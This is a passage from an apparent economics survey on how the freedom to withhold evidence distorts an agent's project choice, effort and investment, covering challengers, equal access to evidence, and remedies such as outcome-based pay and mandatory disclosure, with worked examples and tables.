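Suppose that only the challenger can have evidence, that α is below 1, and that all projects have the same lowest and highest possible outcomes. If F is strongly riskier than G and both are available, the agent does not choose F in any equilibrium, even as part of a random mix (Theorem 3). F and G have equal means, but F has the larger shortfall, so G gives the higher payoff.

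The theorem requires q2 to be strictly between 0 and 1, although the published version allows q2 = 1. If q2 = 1, the challenger always has evidence, so when all projects have the same highest outcome, silence can only mean that this outcome occurred. The agent's payoff is then the project's mean, so the agent is indifferent between F and G.

The formula also shows how much the agent will sacrifice for safety. An agent that the observer expects to choose G will stay with it as long as F's mean is higher by no more than

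[(1−α)q2/α] × [S_F(x̂) − S_G(x̂)].

In the earlier example, F yields 0 or 12 with equal chance, and G yields 6 with probability 0.8 and 0 or 12 with probability 0.1 each. With q2 = ½ and α = ½, the agent chooses G unless F's mean exceeds G's by at least about 1.09. With α = 0, the agent chooses G however large F's prize is, because it gets no credit for any result above x̂.

### How much caution can cost

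Theorem 4 gives the worst-case ratio when only the challenger can disclose:

R = α/[α + (1−α)q2].

The proof is shorter than the one for the agent alone. Suppose the agent chooses F in equilibrium and G is a first-best project. Leaving out the term (1−α)(1−q2)x̂, which is the same for both, we have

αE_G(x) + (1−α)q2E_G min{x, x̂} ≤ αE_F(x) + (1−α)q2E_F min{x, x̂}.

The second term on the left cannot be negative, so we can drop it. On the right, min{x, x̂} is never more than x, so we can replace it by x. This leaves

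αE_G(x) ≤ [α + (1−α)q2]E_F(x),

which is the bound. The argument extends to an agent that randomises in the same way as before.

A sure project and a long shot again come close to the bound. Let α = ¼ and q2 = ⅓, so that R is ½. Suppose the observer expects the agent to choose a project that always yields 4, so that x̂ = 4. Apart from a term that is the same for both projects, the agent's payoff is ¼ of the true outcome x plus ¼ of min{x, x̂}. The sure project is therefore worth 1 + 1 = 2. A long shot with a mean of 8 is worth about 2 + 0 if it almost always fails, because the second part of the payoff counts a success as only 4. The agent will therefore choose a certain 4 over a long shot with a mean of almost 8.

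The table compares the two cases for an agent with α = ¼.

| Evidence probability of the party that can disclose | R if only the agent can disclose | R if only the challenger can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

With α = 0, the agent can lose everything. The observer's belief can never rise above x̂, and with a sure project it never falls below x̂. Every sure project on the list is therefore an equilibrium choice, even one that always yields 0. An agent that relies on its opponent to reveal a success is not guaranteed half of the first-best payoff, as it would be if it could disclose for itself.

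### Why unravelling fails after a switch

R is lowest when the challenger always has evidence. This may seem odd, because unravelling should then lead to full disclosure, and the agent should choose a first-best project.

Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent who chooses between a certain outcome of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Let α = 0 and q2 = 1. If the observer expects the agent to choose the certain 1, it takes silence to mean 1. If the agent secretly switches to the gamble, the challenger reveals a 0 but stays silent about a 100, which leaves the observer believing the outcome is 1. Switching would therefore lower the agent's expected payoff from 1 to ½, so it stays with the certain 1 and gives up a project with an expected value of 50.

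Unravelling works for the project that the observer expects. The observer reads silence as the best outcome that project can produce. But the observer does not know that the agent has switched to a project with a much better best outcome, so it still reads silence as the best outcome of the expected project.

There is also a good equilibrium, in which the observer expects the gamble and takes silence to mean 100. The challenger shows a 0 and gains nothing by hiding a 100, so the agent gets 50 on average. If the agent switched to the certain 1, the challenger would show it and the agent would get 1. When the challenger always has evidence, choosing a first-best project is an equilibrium for any list of projects. The observer takes silence to mean the best outcome of that project, so an agent who switches can earn no more on average than the new project's mean.

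If all projects have the same set of possible outcomes and the challenger always has evidence, the only equilibrium is the efficient one. The observer then infers from silence that the outcome is 100, whichever project they expect. But this depends on the challenger being almost certain to have evidence. Suppose the safe project yields 1 with probability 0.998, and 0 or 100 with probability 0.001 each, and the gamble also has a negligible chance of yielding 1. With q2 = 0.99, an observer who expects the safe project estimates the outcome at about 10 after silence, so the agent switches to the gamble. With q2 = 0.9, the estimate is only about 2, and the agent stays with the safe project. For any q2 below 1, projects with the same possible outcomes can still bring the agent arbitrarily close to the bound.

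### When both sides may have evidence

Now let the agent and the challenger have evidence independently, with probabilities q1 and q2. If neither has evidence, the observer believes x̂. If only the agent has it, the belief is max{x, x̂}, and if only the challenger has it, the belief is min{x, x̂}. If both have it, one of them will want to show it, so the belief is x. The agent's payoff is therefore

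αE_F(x) + (1−α)[(1−q1)(1−q2)x̂ + q1(1−q2)E_F max{x, x̂} + q2(1−q1)E_F min{x, x̂} + q1q2E_F(x)].

Since min{x, x̂} equals x + x̂ − max{x, x̂}, we can remove it from the formula. Collecting terms gives

[α + (1−α)q2]E_F(x) + (1−α)[(1−q1)x̂ + (q1−q2)E_F max{x, x̂}].

This has the same form as the payoff of an agent without a challenger. Theorem 5 states the result. If q1 is at least q2 and q2 is below 1, the equilibria are the same as in a game where only the agent can disclose, with

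- outcome weight α + (1−α)q2, and
- evidence probability (q1−q2)/(1−q2).

The same substitution works in the averaging equation that determines x̂, so the observer's beliefs match too. If q2 exceeds q1, the game likewise reduces to one where only the challenger can disclose, with outcome weight α + (1−α)q1 and evidence probability (q2−q1)/(1−q1).

Disclosure by the side with less access to evidence has the same effect as making the agent care more about the true outcome, and only the other side's extra access can distort the agent's choice. An agent with more access than its challenger still takes too much risk, and one with less is still too cautious.

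If q1 and q2 both equal q, the term with max{x, x̂} disappears and the payoff is

[α + (1−α)q]E_F(x) + (1−α)(1−q)x̂.

This equals the agent's payoff in the benchmark with non-selective disclosure, so the agent picks a first-best project unless α = q = 0.

The agent reveals a result above x̂ whenever it has evidence, and the challenger reveals a result below x̂ whenever the challenger has evidence. With equal access, good and bad results are therefore equally likely to come out, even though each side reveals results selectively. Observers then learn nothing about the result from silence, so x̂ equals the project's mean as long as q is below 1.

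In the original choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6, let α = 0 and q1 = q2 = ½. Suppose the observer expects the agent to take the 4, but the agent secretly gambles. The observer's average belief is then 4 if neither side has evidence, 5 if only the agent has it, 2 if only the challenger has it and 3 if both do. These cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 3.5, and the agent does better by taking the 4. Without the challenger, gambling would have given it an average of 4.5.

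A challenger may make the agent less open. In the lottery over 0, 3 and 12, an agent with q1 = 0.9 and no challenger shows a 3, because the observer would otherwise estimate the result at 1.25. When the agent faces a challenger with equal access, the observer would estimate 5 if neither showed the result, so the agent hides the 3 and the challenger shows it.

### How close to equal the access must be

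Putting the adjusted values into the earlier formulas gives the worst-case ratio for any pair of evidence probabilities. Suppose α = 0, q1 = 0.6 and q2 = 0.2. The adjusted outcome weight is 0.2 and the agent's adjusted evidence probability is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so

R = (0.2 + 0.8·0.5)/(0.2 + 0.8·0.5·1.5) = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

If we swap the probabilities, the adjusted values are the same but the challenger has the surplus:

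R = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8·0.5) = 1/3.

| Challenger's evidence probability q2 | R if q1 = 0.2 | R if q1 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Better access to evidence for the side that has less always raises the worst-case payoff, but better access for the side that already has more can lower it. An agent who has evidence 20% of the time (q1 = 0.2) is guaranteed 56% of the first-best payoff with no challenger, but only 25% with a challenger who has evidence 80% of the time. We might expect similar caution from anyone whose decisions are scrutinized mainly after they have gone wrong.

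Even a poorly informed challenger gives some protection against excessive risk. If the challenger's level of access, q2, is 0.2 and the agent's is higher, the agent keeps at least 72% of the first-best payoff, even when α = 0.

Exactly equal access guarantees the best choice for every list of projects, but a particular list may not require it. In the choice between 4 and the gamble on 0 or 6, with α = 0 and q1 = ½, the agent always gambles if there is no challenger. The agent gambles three quarters of the time if q2 is 0.1, and never gambles if q2 is ¼ or higher.

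### What equal access requires

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that Theorem 5 holds for any correlation between the two sides' access to evidence, because only each side's overall probability of having it, q1 or q2, matters. In the example with q1 = q2 = ½, a secret gamble earns 3.5 whether the two sides only ever have evidence at the same time or exactly one side has it each time.

The challenger uses only bad results and the agent only good ones, so the challenger's chance of proving a bad result must match the agent's chance of proving a good one. A challenger that could discover only failures would do just as well. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that equal access is probably the best available remedy in elections, where voters cannot write the incumbent a contract, and that a free press can help maintain it. But an incumbent who controls the ministries that collect the data may well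 have better access than her rivals.

The second party's interests matter more than the number of people who can disclose. Suppose α = 0 and the agent and a second party each have evidence 10% of the time, independently. If the second party is a challenger, the agent chooses a first-best project. If the second party is an ally who also wants the observer's belief to be high, the two act like a single agent who has evidence 19% of the time, and R is only 0.55.

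Many people who can disclose an agent's result are partly allied with the agent and partly opposed. In *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, Onuchic and Ramos (2023) study colleagues whose joint result may help one member's reputation more than another's. The team combines its members' wishes under a disclosure rule, which could, for example, let any member disclose alone or require more agreement. In equilibrium, teams often disclose only some results. However, the members choose how much to contribute to the team, so the model does not settle whether a partly opposed colleague would correct an agent's taste for risk.

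A challenger may also hold different evidence from the agent, or find it costly to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study both possibilities in a model where no one chooses a project. Two parties may each receive an independent signal about an unknown fact, and each wants to either raise or lower a decision maker's belief about it. If disclosure is free, each party discloses what it would have disclosed alone, whether the other is an ally or an opponent.

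If disclosure is costly, each party discloses less when the other discloses more. A party that is only just willing to pay the cost has better news than the decision maker would infer from its silence. If it stays silent, it expects the other party's evidence to partly correct that inference, so it gains less by disclosing. Kartik and colleagues find that adding a second party can therefore leave the decision maker worse off, even if the two parties have opposing interests. If hiding evidence is costly, for example because of fines, each party discloses more when the other does, and a second party always helps the decision maker.

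These results suggest that equal access may not be enough when disclosure is costly. In the project model, a challenger facing a disclosure cost would not reveal results only slightly below x̂. If the agent could still show its modest successes at no cost, good results would be more likely to be revealed than bad ones.

An incumbent may also face no challenger. In *Challenger Entry and Electoral Accountability*, Morrier notes that challengers' public criticism may strengthen an incumbent's incentives to carry out desirable policies, but that comparable election models assume someone always runs against her. Morrier instead models the decision to run. If nobody runs and no one else has reason to publicise the incumbent's failures, only she can reveal the results, so she again has a reason to gamble.

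## Can freedom to withhold results improve the agent's effort or later decisions?

In the project model, the agent chooses a project and then only decides what to show. But early results also help people decide how much more to put into a project, and many projects need hard work before they produce any results. Guttman and Meng add a later decision to the model and find that the freedom to withhold results still does harm. Luo (2022), in *Moral Hazard and the Corporate Information Environment*, adds effort and finds that it can help.

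### Using the evidence to decide how much to invest

Guttman and Meng describe a carmaker that commits itself to either electric vehicles or hybrids, later learns how promising the technology is, and then decides how much to invest in it. If the technology has productivity x and the manager invests I, the profit is

2√(xI) − I.

A manager who knows x does best to invest exactly x, which gives a profit of x. A manager who doesn't know x has to choose one scale for every possible value. Her expected profit is 2√I·E(√x) − I, which is highest when √I equals E(√x), and the profit is then (E√x)². The difference between the two expected profits is

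E(x) − (E√x)² = Var(√x).

Guttman and Meng call this difference the cost of ignorance. It is larger for a riskier project because a single scale fits a wide range of productivities badly.

The two projects have the same average productivity, and each one's productivity is uniformly distributed, so every value in its range is equally likely. Suppose the safe project's productivity lies between 6 and 12 and the risky project's between 0 and 18. An informed manager earns 9 on average from either project, but an uninformed manager earns 8.92 from the safe one and 8 from the risky one. The safe project is therefore better for the manager whenever the manager might remain uninformed.

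The freedom to withhold favours the risky project, as in Theorem 1, because its average shortfall below the silence belief x̂ is larger. Guttman and Meng write α for the weight on the share price, but here α remains the weight on the true outcome. With H for the risky project and L for the safe one, the manager prefers the risky project if

(1−α)q1[S_H(x̂) − S_L(x̂)] > α(1−q1)[Var(√x_H) − Var(√x_L)].

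The left-hand side is the increase in expected share price from the risky project when she is informed, and the right-hand side is the reduction in her expected profit from the project when she is uninformed. The last bracket is about 0.92 in the example.

This model has only one equilibrium for any values of α and q1. When investors think the risky project is more likely, they place a lower value on a firm that discloses nothing. The manager then gains less from hiding bad news, and her gain falls by more for the risky project. So the more investors expect the risky project, the less she prefers it, and she can be indifferent at no more than one level of expectation. Ben-Porath and colleagues allow any list of projects and any distributions, so they can't rule out several equilibria.

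The table shows the equilibrium when α is one half.

| Evidence probability q1 | Probability of choosing the risky project | Expected profit | Loss compared with the safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 8.93 | 0 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 8.95 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 8.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.42 | 1 | 8.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 8.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 8.95 | 0.05 |

The loss first rises with q1 because a better-informed manager has more to gain from hiding bad news and is less likely to set the scale without knowing the productivity, and both make the risky project more attractive to her. Once she always chooses that project, a higher q1 can't worsen her choice. The loss then falls because she is less likely to set the scale uninformed.

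Better information can therefore lower profits. Profits average 8.95 when the manager has a 38% chance of being informed, but 8.42 when she has a 42% chance. They don't recover until her chance reaches about 95%. If she had to disclose whatever she learned, she would always choose the safe project, and better information would always raise profits.

In this model, the freedom to withhold results makes the manager overspend on information but doesn't improve her later decision. Investors can't see how much she invests, so she always picks the most profitable scale given what she knows, whether or not she discloses it.

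The harm depends on diminishing returns to investment. Guttman and Meng note that if returns increased with scale, the risky project would also have the higher expected profit, so the manager would be right to choose it.

### Working to have a project at all

In Luo's model, a manager chooses how hard to work on starting a risky, long-term project. Effort e gives her a probability e of getting the project and costs her C(e). The project's value x may be negative, but its mean μ is positive. Without the project, the firm gains nothing.

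If the manager gets the project, she receives verifiable evidence of its value with probability q1. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news, has no evidence or has no project. Her pay rises with the share price. The question is which disclosure rule would make her work hardest.

Forcing her to publish everything might seem best, since the share price would then reflect her work most closely. To see why it isn't, suppose the rule has her show an outcome x with probability D(x). If her pay equals the share price, a little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate

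q1E[(x − x̂)D(x)].

Two effects make this gain largest under selective disclosure. If x̂ stays fixed, the agent gains most by showing every result above x̂ and hiding every result below it. Luo calls this the protection effect, because the agent no longer risks a fall in the share price if the project goes badly.

The second effect works through x̂. Investors' average estimate must equal the firm's average value, so

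x̂ + e·q1E[(x − x̂)D(x)] = eμ.

Dividing by e and rearranging shows that the gain from effort equals μ − x̂/e. For a given level of effort, the incentive is therefore strongest under the rule that makes investors think worst of silence. Selective disclosure has this effect because managers reveal good results and stay silent about bad ones. Luo calls this the punishment effect. A manager without a project is always silent, so the lower price after silence hurts her more than a manager who may have good news to reveal.

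Luo proves that selective disclosure is the only rule that maximises effort, as long as pay always rises with the share price and the cost of effort rises steeply enough. This holds even if pay also depends partly on the final outcome.

For example, suppose the project is worth 12 or −4 with equal probability, and effort e costs 4e². The project is worth 4 on average, so the efficient effort is 0.5. With q1 = ½, forced disclosure produces an effort of only 0.22. Investors value a silent firm at 0.49, and a manager who gets the project reveals its value half the time, for an average of 4. If she can withhold bad news, a manager with the project reveals a 12 a quarter of the time and never reveals a −4. Effort rises to 0.36, but the value of a silent firm falls to 0.40.

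The table extends the example to other values of q1. The net value is the project's expected value minus the cost of effort.

| Evidence probability q1 | Effort, forced disclosure | Effort, selective disclosure | Net value, forced disclosure | Net value, selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 2/3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
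| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Selective disclosure always produces more effort, but when q1 is above two thirds, investors think so badly of silence that the manager works harder than the project is worth. Luo's main model leaves out this problem because the board wants as much effort as possible and the manager bears the burden. In a variant where the firm pays for research instead, selective disclosure can lead to too much spending. It is the best rule only when q1 is at most μ/E max{x, 0}, which is also two thirds in this example.

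### Why the conclusion reverses

In the basic project model, every project is equally likely to yield evidence, so the option to hide bad results rewards the agent only for choosing a project with more widely spread outcomes. In Luo's model, a manager who makes no effort has no project and therefore no evidence, so the option rewards her for having a project at all.

The same force leads firms in Wen's model to make unprofitable investments so that they have something to disclose. Here it can help, because the manager would otherwise work too little. She alone bears the burden of extra effort, while investors who can't see it often give her no more credit than they would give an idle manager.

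The result therefore depends on investors being unable to recognise an idle manager. If they could, they would value her firm at 0. A firm with a project would have an average price of μ under any disclosure rule, because investors' estimates are right on average. A manager whose pay equals the share price would then choose the efficient effort under any rule. Luo argues that idleness is hard to detect in a large firm, where a manager can easily start a token project that looks like a real one. If pay is proportional to the share price, selective disclosure remains the best rule unless investors always recognise an idle manager.

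A board could also protect the manager by promising not to cut her pay for losses, and then require full disclosure. But her pay usually has to address other problems too. Luo considers a manager who can also divert cash from the firm's existing business. Her pay must then fall whenever the firm's value falls, or she would gain by taking some of the cash. Under such a scheme, selective disclosure is again the best way to encourage effort on the new project.

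### Hidden investment when evidence arrives over time

Lee and Marinovic (2023), in *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency*, study a manager who secretly invests at the start to raise the chance that her firm is of high quality. The investment makes favorable evidence more likely but does not affect whether any evidence arrives. Proof of the firm's quality reaches her at a random time, and she can pay to make it arrive sooner. She wants the share price to be high throughout, so she shows good news immediately and never shows bad news.

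A low-quality firm stays silent forever, so investors become more suspicious as time passes. If proof arrives at a rate of 10% a year and investors start with an even chance of high quality, after ten years of silence they put the chance at 27%. A manager who still has no evidence thinks the chance is higher than investors do. Once the gap between their estimates is large enough, she starts paying for information, hoping to find good news. Because investors anticipate this, the price falls faster.

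We can see how the freedom to withhold affects her investment by calculating how much of the value of a small improvement in quality she captures through the share price. We use the rates in one of Lee and Marinovic's illustrations, with a discount rate of 10% and investors who initially put the chance of high quality at 50%.

- If investors could see the investment, she would capture all of its value.
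- If she had to disclose evidence as soon as it arrived, she would capture 50%, because the price doesn't reflect the improvement until she has proof.
- If she could withhold the same evidence, she would capture only 39%, because low quality costs her less when she can hide it.
- If she could withhold evidence and also paid to raise its arrival rate from 10% to 35% a year, she would capture 71%.

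The freedom to withhold results weakens a manager's incentive to invest if the supply of evidence is fixed, but when she can look for more evidence, it can strengthen that incentive by giving her a reason to look. If she had to publish everything, she would gain nothing on average by looking, since investors' beliefs are already correct on average.

The gain has a cost, because the manager pays for information that may only correct the share price. Lee and Marinovic consider deadlines by which she must reveal what she knows. Deadlines reduce her spending on information, but they can also reduce her investment in quality. If investment is so expensive that it hardly responds to information, deadlines can both save money and raise investment.

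### When a team decides what to show

The freedom to withhold results can also affect how much colleagues help one another. Onuchic and Ramos find that team members may work harder when their team discloses only some of its results, depending on how the team makes decisions and produces results.

For example, suppose a joint project has an independent 50% chance of turning out well for each of two colleagues, and otherwise turns out badly. A good result is worth 1 to a colleague's reputation and a bad one is worth 0. Everyone knows the team has evidence of both results, but the team can only publish both or neither.

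If either member can publish alone, silence means that both results were bad, so observers credit each member with 0. If both members must agree, a member with a bad result will veto publication. The team then stays silent in three of the four possible cases, so observers credit each member with 1/3, and unravelling fails even though observers know the team has evidence.

The two rules reward different kinds of effort. If either member can publish alone, each gains fully from improving their own result and nothing from improving their colleague's. If both must agree, a member with a good result needs the colleague to have one too. A small increase in either member's chance of a good result is then worth a third as much to each member as the same increase in their own chance would be if they could publish alone. Requiring agreement therefore encourages more effort if the effort helps the colleague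 more than twice as much as it helps the member who makes it.

When a group stays silent, observers may also blame some members more than others. In the theory and experiment in *Disclosure in Groups* (Avoyan and Onuchic, 2025), observers are generally sceptical of a silent group, but which members they suspect most depends on how the group makes its decisions.

### Choosing a project and working on it

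A rule that encourages effort may also encourage the manager to work on the wrong project. Suppose the manager in the earlier example, who can work towards a project worth 12 or −4 with q1 = ½, can instead choose one worth 20 or −14. The new project has a lower mean, 3 instead of 4, but if she can hide any loss, she prefers it because she can show a 20. Her effort rises to 0.68, and the net value falls from 0.92 to 0.20. Forced disclosure would lead her to choose the better project but reduce her effort to 0.22, for a net value of 0.68.

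Luo finds a rule that does better than either. The manager must disclose bad results that are much more likely under the worse project than under the better one, and may hide the rest. In the example, she must disclose a loss of 14 but may hide a loss of 4. She then chooses the better project and works as hard on it as she would with full discretion, so the net value returns to 0.92.

Usually both projects can produce large losses, so the rule will sometimes force a manager who chose well to disclose one, which reduces her effort somewhat. If both projects' values follow bell-shaped distributions, the rule typically requires her to disclose large losses and lets her hide moderate ones. If the riskier project's mean is also at least as high as the safer one's, full discretion leads her to choose the riskier project and still produces the most effort.

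Freedom to withhold results can help when an agent would otherwise work too little, if the extra work is what gives it results to show. But when the agent is choosing among projects that are equally likely to yield evidence, this freedom pushes it towards the one with more bad results to hide.

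## Which rules and contracts reduce the distortion?

The agent takes worse gambles because it gains from the observer's interim belief and can hide a bad result. A contract can remove the first cause by not tying the agent's reward to that belief. The second cause disappears if the agent always has evidence or must publish whatever evidence it has.

### Paying only for the final outcome

An agent whose payoff depends only on the true outcome (α = 1) picks a first-best project, no matter what it can hide. Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore expect stockholders to tie a manager's pay more closely to final profits. Even stockholders who may have to sell early would want this in advance. For example, if the manager chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6, with α = 0 and q1 = ½, this change would raise the average share price from 3 to 4.

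One obstacle is that profits may take years to arrive. The manager needs income in the meantime, and she may value late pay less. Suppose her contract gives equal weight to the interim price and the final profit, but the profit arrives ten years later and she discounts future pay at 10% a year. A dollar of final pay is worth 39 cents to her, so her effective α is 0.39/1.39, or 0.28, instead of 0.5. The share of the first-best payoff that she is sure to deliver, (1+√α)/2, falls from 85% to 76%.

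The firm could instead pay the manager an advance based on the interim price and settle the difference when the profits arrive. But if limited liability caps what she can lose, the firm probably can't make her repay the advance if the project turns out badly.

A settlement that works in only one direction can strengthen the temptation to gamble. Suppose the firm tops up an advance that proves too low but cannot recover one that proves too high. The manager's pay is then based on the larger of the interim price and the final profit. If investors expect the certain 4 and she secretly gambles, her pay is based on 4 if the profit is 0, and on 6 if the profit is 6, even if she has no evidence of it. The average is 5. If her pay were based only on the interim price, the average would be 4 + q1, which is less than 5 unless she always has evidence.

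Owners may also undo the contract. Once the project is under way, those who need to sell want the manager to publish any good news. If her pay depends only on final profits, she gains nothing by publishing, so the owners have a reason to offer her a bonus if she does. A manager who expects this offer will choose her project as if the original contract had rewarded a high interim price.

Even a small bonus for raising the price can lead the manager to gamble. Suppose she receives 1% of the final profit and has evidence half the time, and that investors expect the certain 4. The gamble lowers the average profit by 1, which costs her 0.01, but a quarter of the time she has proof of a 6, which raises the price by 2. She therefore gambles if she expects a bonus of more than 2% of the price rise, which owners who are about to sell would gladly pay. Publishing the original contract does not help,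 because the owners revise it after she has chosen.

### Making evidence certain

An agent that can publicly commit to always having evidence, at no cost, will do so, and unravelling then restores the first-best choice.

When a public commitment is costly, a partial improvement may be worthless. In the choice between 4 and the gamble, an agent with α = 0 and an initial q1 of 0.1 would pay nothing to raise q1 to 0.5, at most 0.5 to raise it to 0.75, and at most 1 to raise it to certainty.

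An agent that cares even slightly about the true outcome could also commit publicly to having no evidence. With nothing to show, it would again choose a first-best project. But the observer would have to be sure that the agent had no evidence, and the agent could not use early results for other purposes, such as deciding how much more to invest.

If the observer cannot see whether the agent has bought evidence, the agent may have to buy it just to avoid suspicion. Suppose the agent starts with no evidence, cares very slightly about the true outcome, and can secretly buy certain proof. If proof costs 1.1, there is an equilibrium in which the agent takes the 4 and buys nothing, and the observer takes silence to mean 4. The agent has no reason to deviate because secretly gambling and buying proof would bring 5 on average, or 3.9 after the cost.

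If proof costs 0.9, the same gamble brings 4.1, so this equilibrium disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, the agent still chooses the better project, which yields 4, but buys proof and shows it because the observer would otherwise assume it was hiding a 0. The agent keeps only 3.1, so cheaper proof can leave it worse off.

Agents also invest too much in information in models where they do not choose a project. In *A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (2026), a manager who can withhold bad news puts more effort into becoming informed than is efficient. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, find that parties invest too much in secretly gathering information before they write a contract. Each party also tends to gather as much as the other expects. Their analysis gives a reason for mandatory disclosure laws.

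### Requiring disclosure

In the project model, requiring the agent to publish all its evidence removes the distortion. But someone has to enforce the rule, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether an agent that publishes nothing is hiding bad news or has no evidence.

Imperfect enforcement can still reduce the distortion. Suppose an auditor imposes no fine but uncovers half of the results that the agent hides, early enough to change the observer's belief. This auditor has the same effect as an opponent with half the agent's access to evidence, because such an opponent would also reveal only results below x̂.

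With α = 0 and q1 = ½, this is just enough to stop the agent from gambling when it could take a certain payoff of 4. If the observer expects the agent to take the 4 but it secretly gambles, the agent gets 4 when it has no evidence, 6 when it has proof of success, and an average of 2 when it has proof of failure. Its average payoff is ½·4 + ¼·6 + ¼·2 = 4, so it gains nothing by gambling. For the worst list of projects, however, the auditor raises the agent's payoff only from 67% to 75% of the first-best.

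Even a perfectly enforced rule can do harm if it covers only hard information, such as earnings, or if the agent would otherwise work too little.

A rule could instead require disclosure of which project the agent chose, and this would restore the first-best choice. But revealing a decision can discourage the people who carry it out. Kawamura (2026), in *Contracting and Disclosure of Managerial Actions*, studies a principal who chooses an action and an agent who decides how hard to work. Under full disclosure, the agent learns when the principal has chosen the action for which effort adds less to output, and then works less, even when the extra output would justify more effort. The principal may therefore do better by disclosing only part of the information.

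### When the rule covers rejected projects

A regulator or investor may also want a record of the projects that a manager considered and turned down. Cheung and Wang (2026) show in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* that requiring such a record can change which projects she considers.

In the model, the manager first decides which projects to consider, then receives private information about them and picks one. After the uncertainty is resolved, an evaluator compares her project with the best one in hindsight. Her payoff falls by K times the difference, where K measures the intensity of scrutiny but can also stand for her own regret.

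Scrutiny can make the agent leave a promising project off the list. It does not affect which project she picks from a given list, because the best result in hindsight is the same whichever she picks.

For example, suppose the market has two equally likely outcomes. A legacy project pays 4 in both, while a novel project pays 8 in the first and 0 in the second. The manager receives one of two equally likely signals. A favourable signal raises the probability of the first outcome to ¾, and an unfavourable one lowers it to ¼. The novel project is worth 6 on average after a favourable signal and 2 after an unfavourable one, so she picks it only after a favourable signal. She earns 5 on average if she considers both projects, compared with 4 if she considers only the legacy project.

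She can still be wrong in two ways. After a favourable signal, there is a one-in-four chance that the novel project pays 0 when the legacy project would have paid 4. After an unfavourable signal, there is a one-in-four chance that the legacy project pays 4 when the novel one would have paid 8. Each mistake occurs one time in eight and costs her 4K in scrutiny, so the expected cost of each is K/2.

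If she must disclose every project she considers, considering both the legacy project and the novel one gives her a payoff of 5 − K. If she can hide the novel project when she rejects it, nobody can blame her for passing it up, and her payoff is 5 − K/2. Considering only the legacy project gives her 4 under either rule.

| Scrutiny K | Projects she considers if she must disclose all of them | Projects she considers if she can keep rejected ones confidential |
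|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both | Both |
| Between 1 and 2 | Legacy only | Both |
| Above 2 | Legacy only | Legacy only |

The mandate therefore shrinks the list of projects and lowers the average return from 5 to 4 when K is between 1 and 2. Confidentiality cannot protect her if she picks the novel project and it fails, so it is no substitute for tolerating failure.

A record of rejected projects can also be useful, for example because colleagues learn from it. If this benefit is worth 0.3 to the manager, she discloses the novel project voluntarily when K is below 0.6, and the mandate shrinks the list only when K is between 1.3 and 2.

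This result is consistent with the benchmark, in which nobody compares the chosen project with those the agent rejected. A rule that covers only the chosen project's result would avoid the extra scrutiny of rejected projects.

Another possible remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who follow an approved procedure, but it can also narrow the options they consider. In Cheung and Wang's medical example, a physician who considers only the two treatments in a guideline achieves an average benefit of 6, with an expected loss from scrutiny of 2K. Adding an experimental treatment raises the average benefit to 6.5 and the expected loss to 3.5K.

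With K = 0.2, the physician prefers to include the experimental treatment, which gives her a payoff of 5.8, compared with 5.6 for staying within the guideline. If a safe harbour lowers K to 0.05 for those who stay within the guideline, her payoff from staying within it rises to 5.9. She then drops the experimental treatment, and her patients lose 0.5 on average. Cheung and Wang suggest combining such protection with an exception for departures that the physician documents and can justify clinically.

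### When disclosure is part of a contract

A mandate can also change the contracts that people write. Lashkarbolookie's *Prosocial Disclosure and Contracts* studies contracts such as sustainability-linked loans, whose terms depend on the borrower's environmental or social performance. The borrower (the agent) divides its effort between two tasks. It can prove the outcome of one task at a cost, but nobody can verify the outcome of the other. Agents differ in how much they care about the outcomes themselves, and the lender (the principal) does not know how much a given agent cares.

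Mandatory disclosure can provide information that makes new contracts possible. But voluntary disclosure has two advantages in this model. The principal may have to offer stronger incentives to persuade the agent to take part, and those incentives encourage effort. Willingness to disclose can also help the principal identify agents who care about the outcome.

The effect of a mandate depends on what would happen without it:

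- If no agent would disclose voluntarily, the mandate makes contracts more efficient.
- If every agent would disclose anyway, the mandate makes contracts less efficient.
- If only some would disclose, the mandate lowers welfare when the prosocial and financial goals strongly reinforce each other. It can raise welfare when the principal would otherwise rely on motivated agents' own concern and give them weak incentives.

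A high rate of voluntary disclosure is therefore not a good reason to make disclosure compulsory in this setting. But the project model has no such contract, so a mandate there removes the reason to gamble without weakening any other incentive.

| Remedy | What it must observe or control | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for the final outcome | The true outcome, and any later change to the contract | Owners reward good news once it exists |
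| Commit to always having evidence | Whether the agent collects evidence | The agent may overspend if the step is hidden and costly |
| Commit to having no evidence | Everything the agent might learn | The agent cannot use early results to make better decisions |
| Require disclosure of the result | Whether a silent agent has evidence | Bad results stay hidden if enforcement is weak, and effort may fall |
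| Require disclosure of rejected projects too | Every project the agent considered | The agent may stop considering novel projects |
| Reveal which project the agent chose | The choice itself | People who carry out the project may work less |
| Give an opponent equal access to evidence | Both sides' chances of having evidence | There may be no opponent, or disclosure may cost the opponent too much |

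## What do laboratory experiments and company data show?

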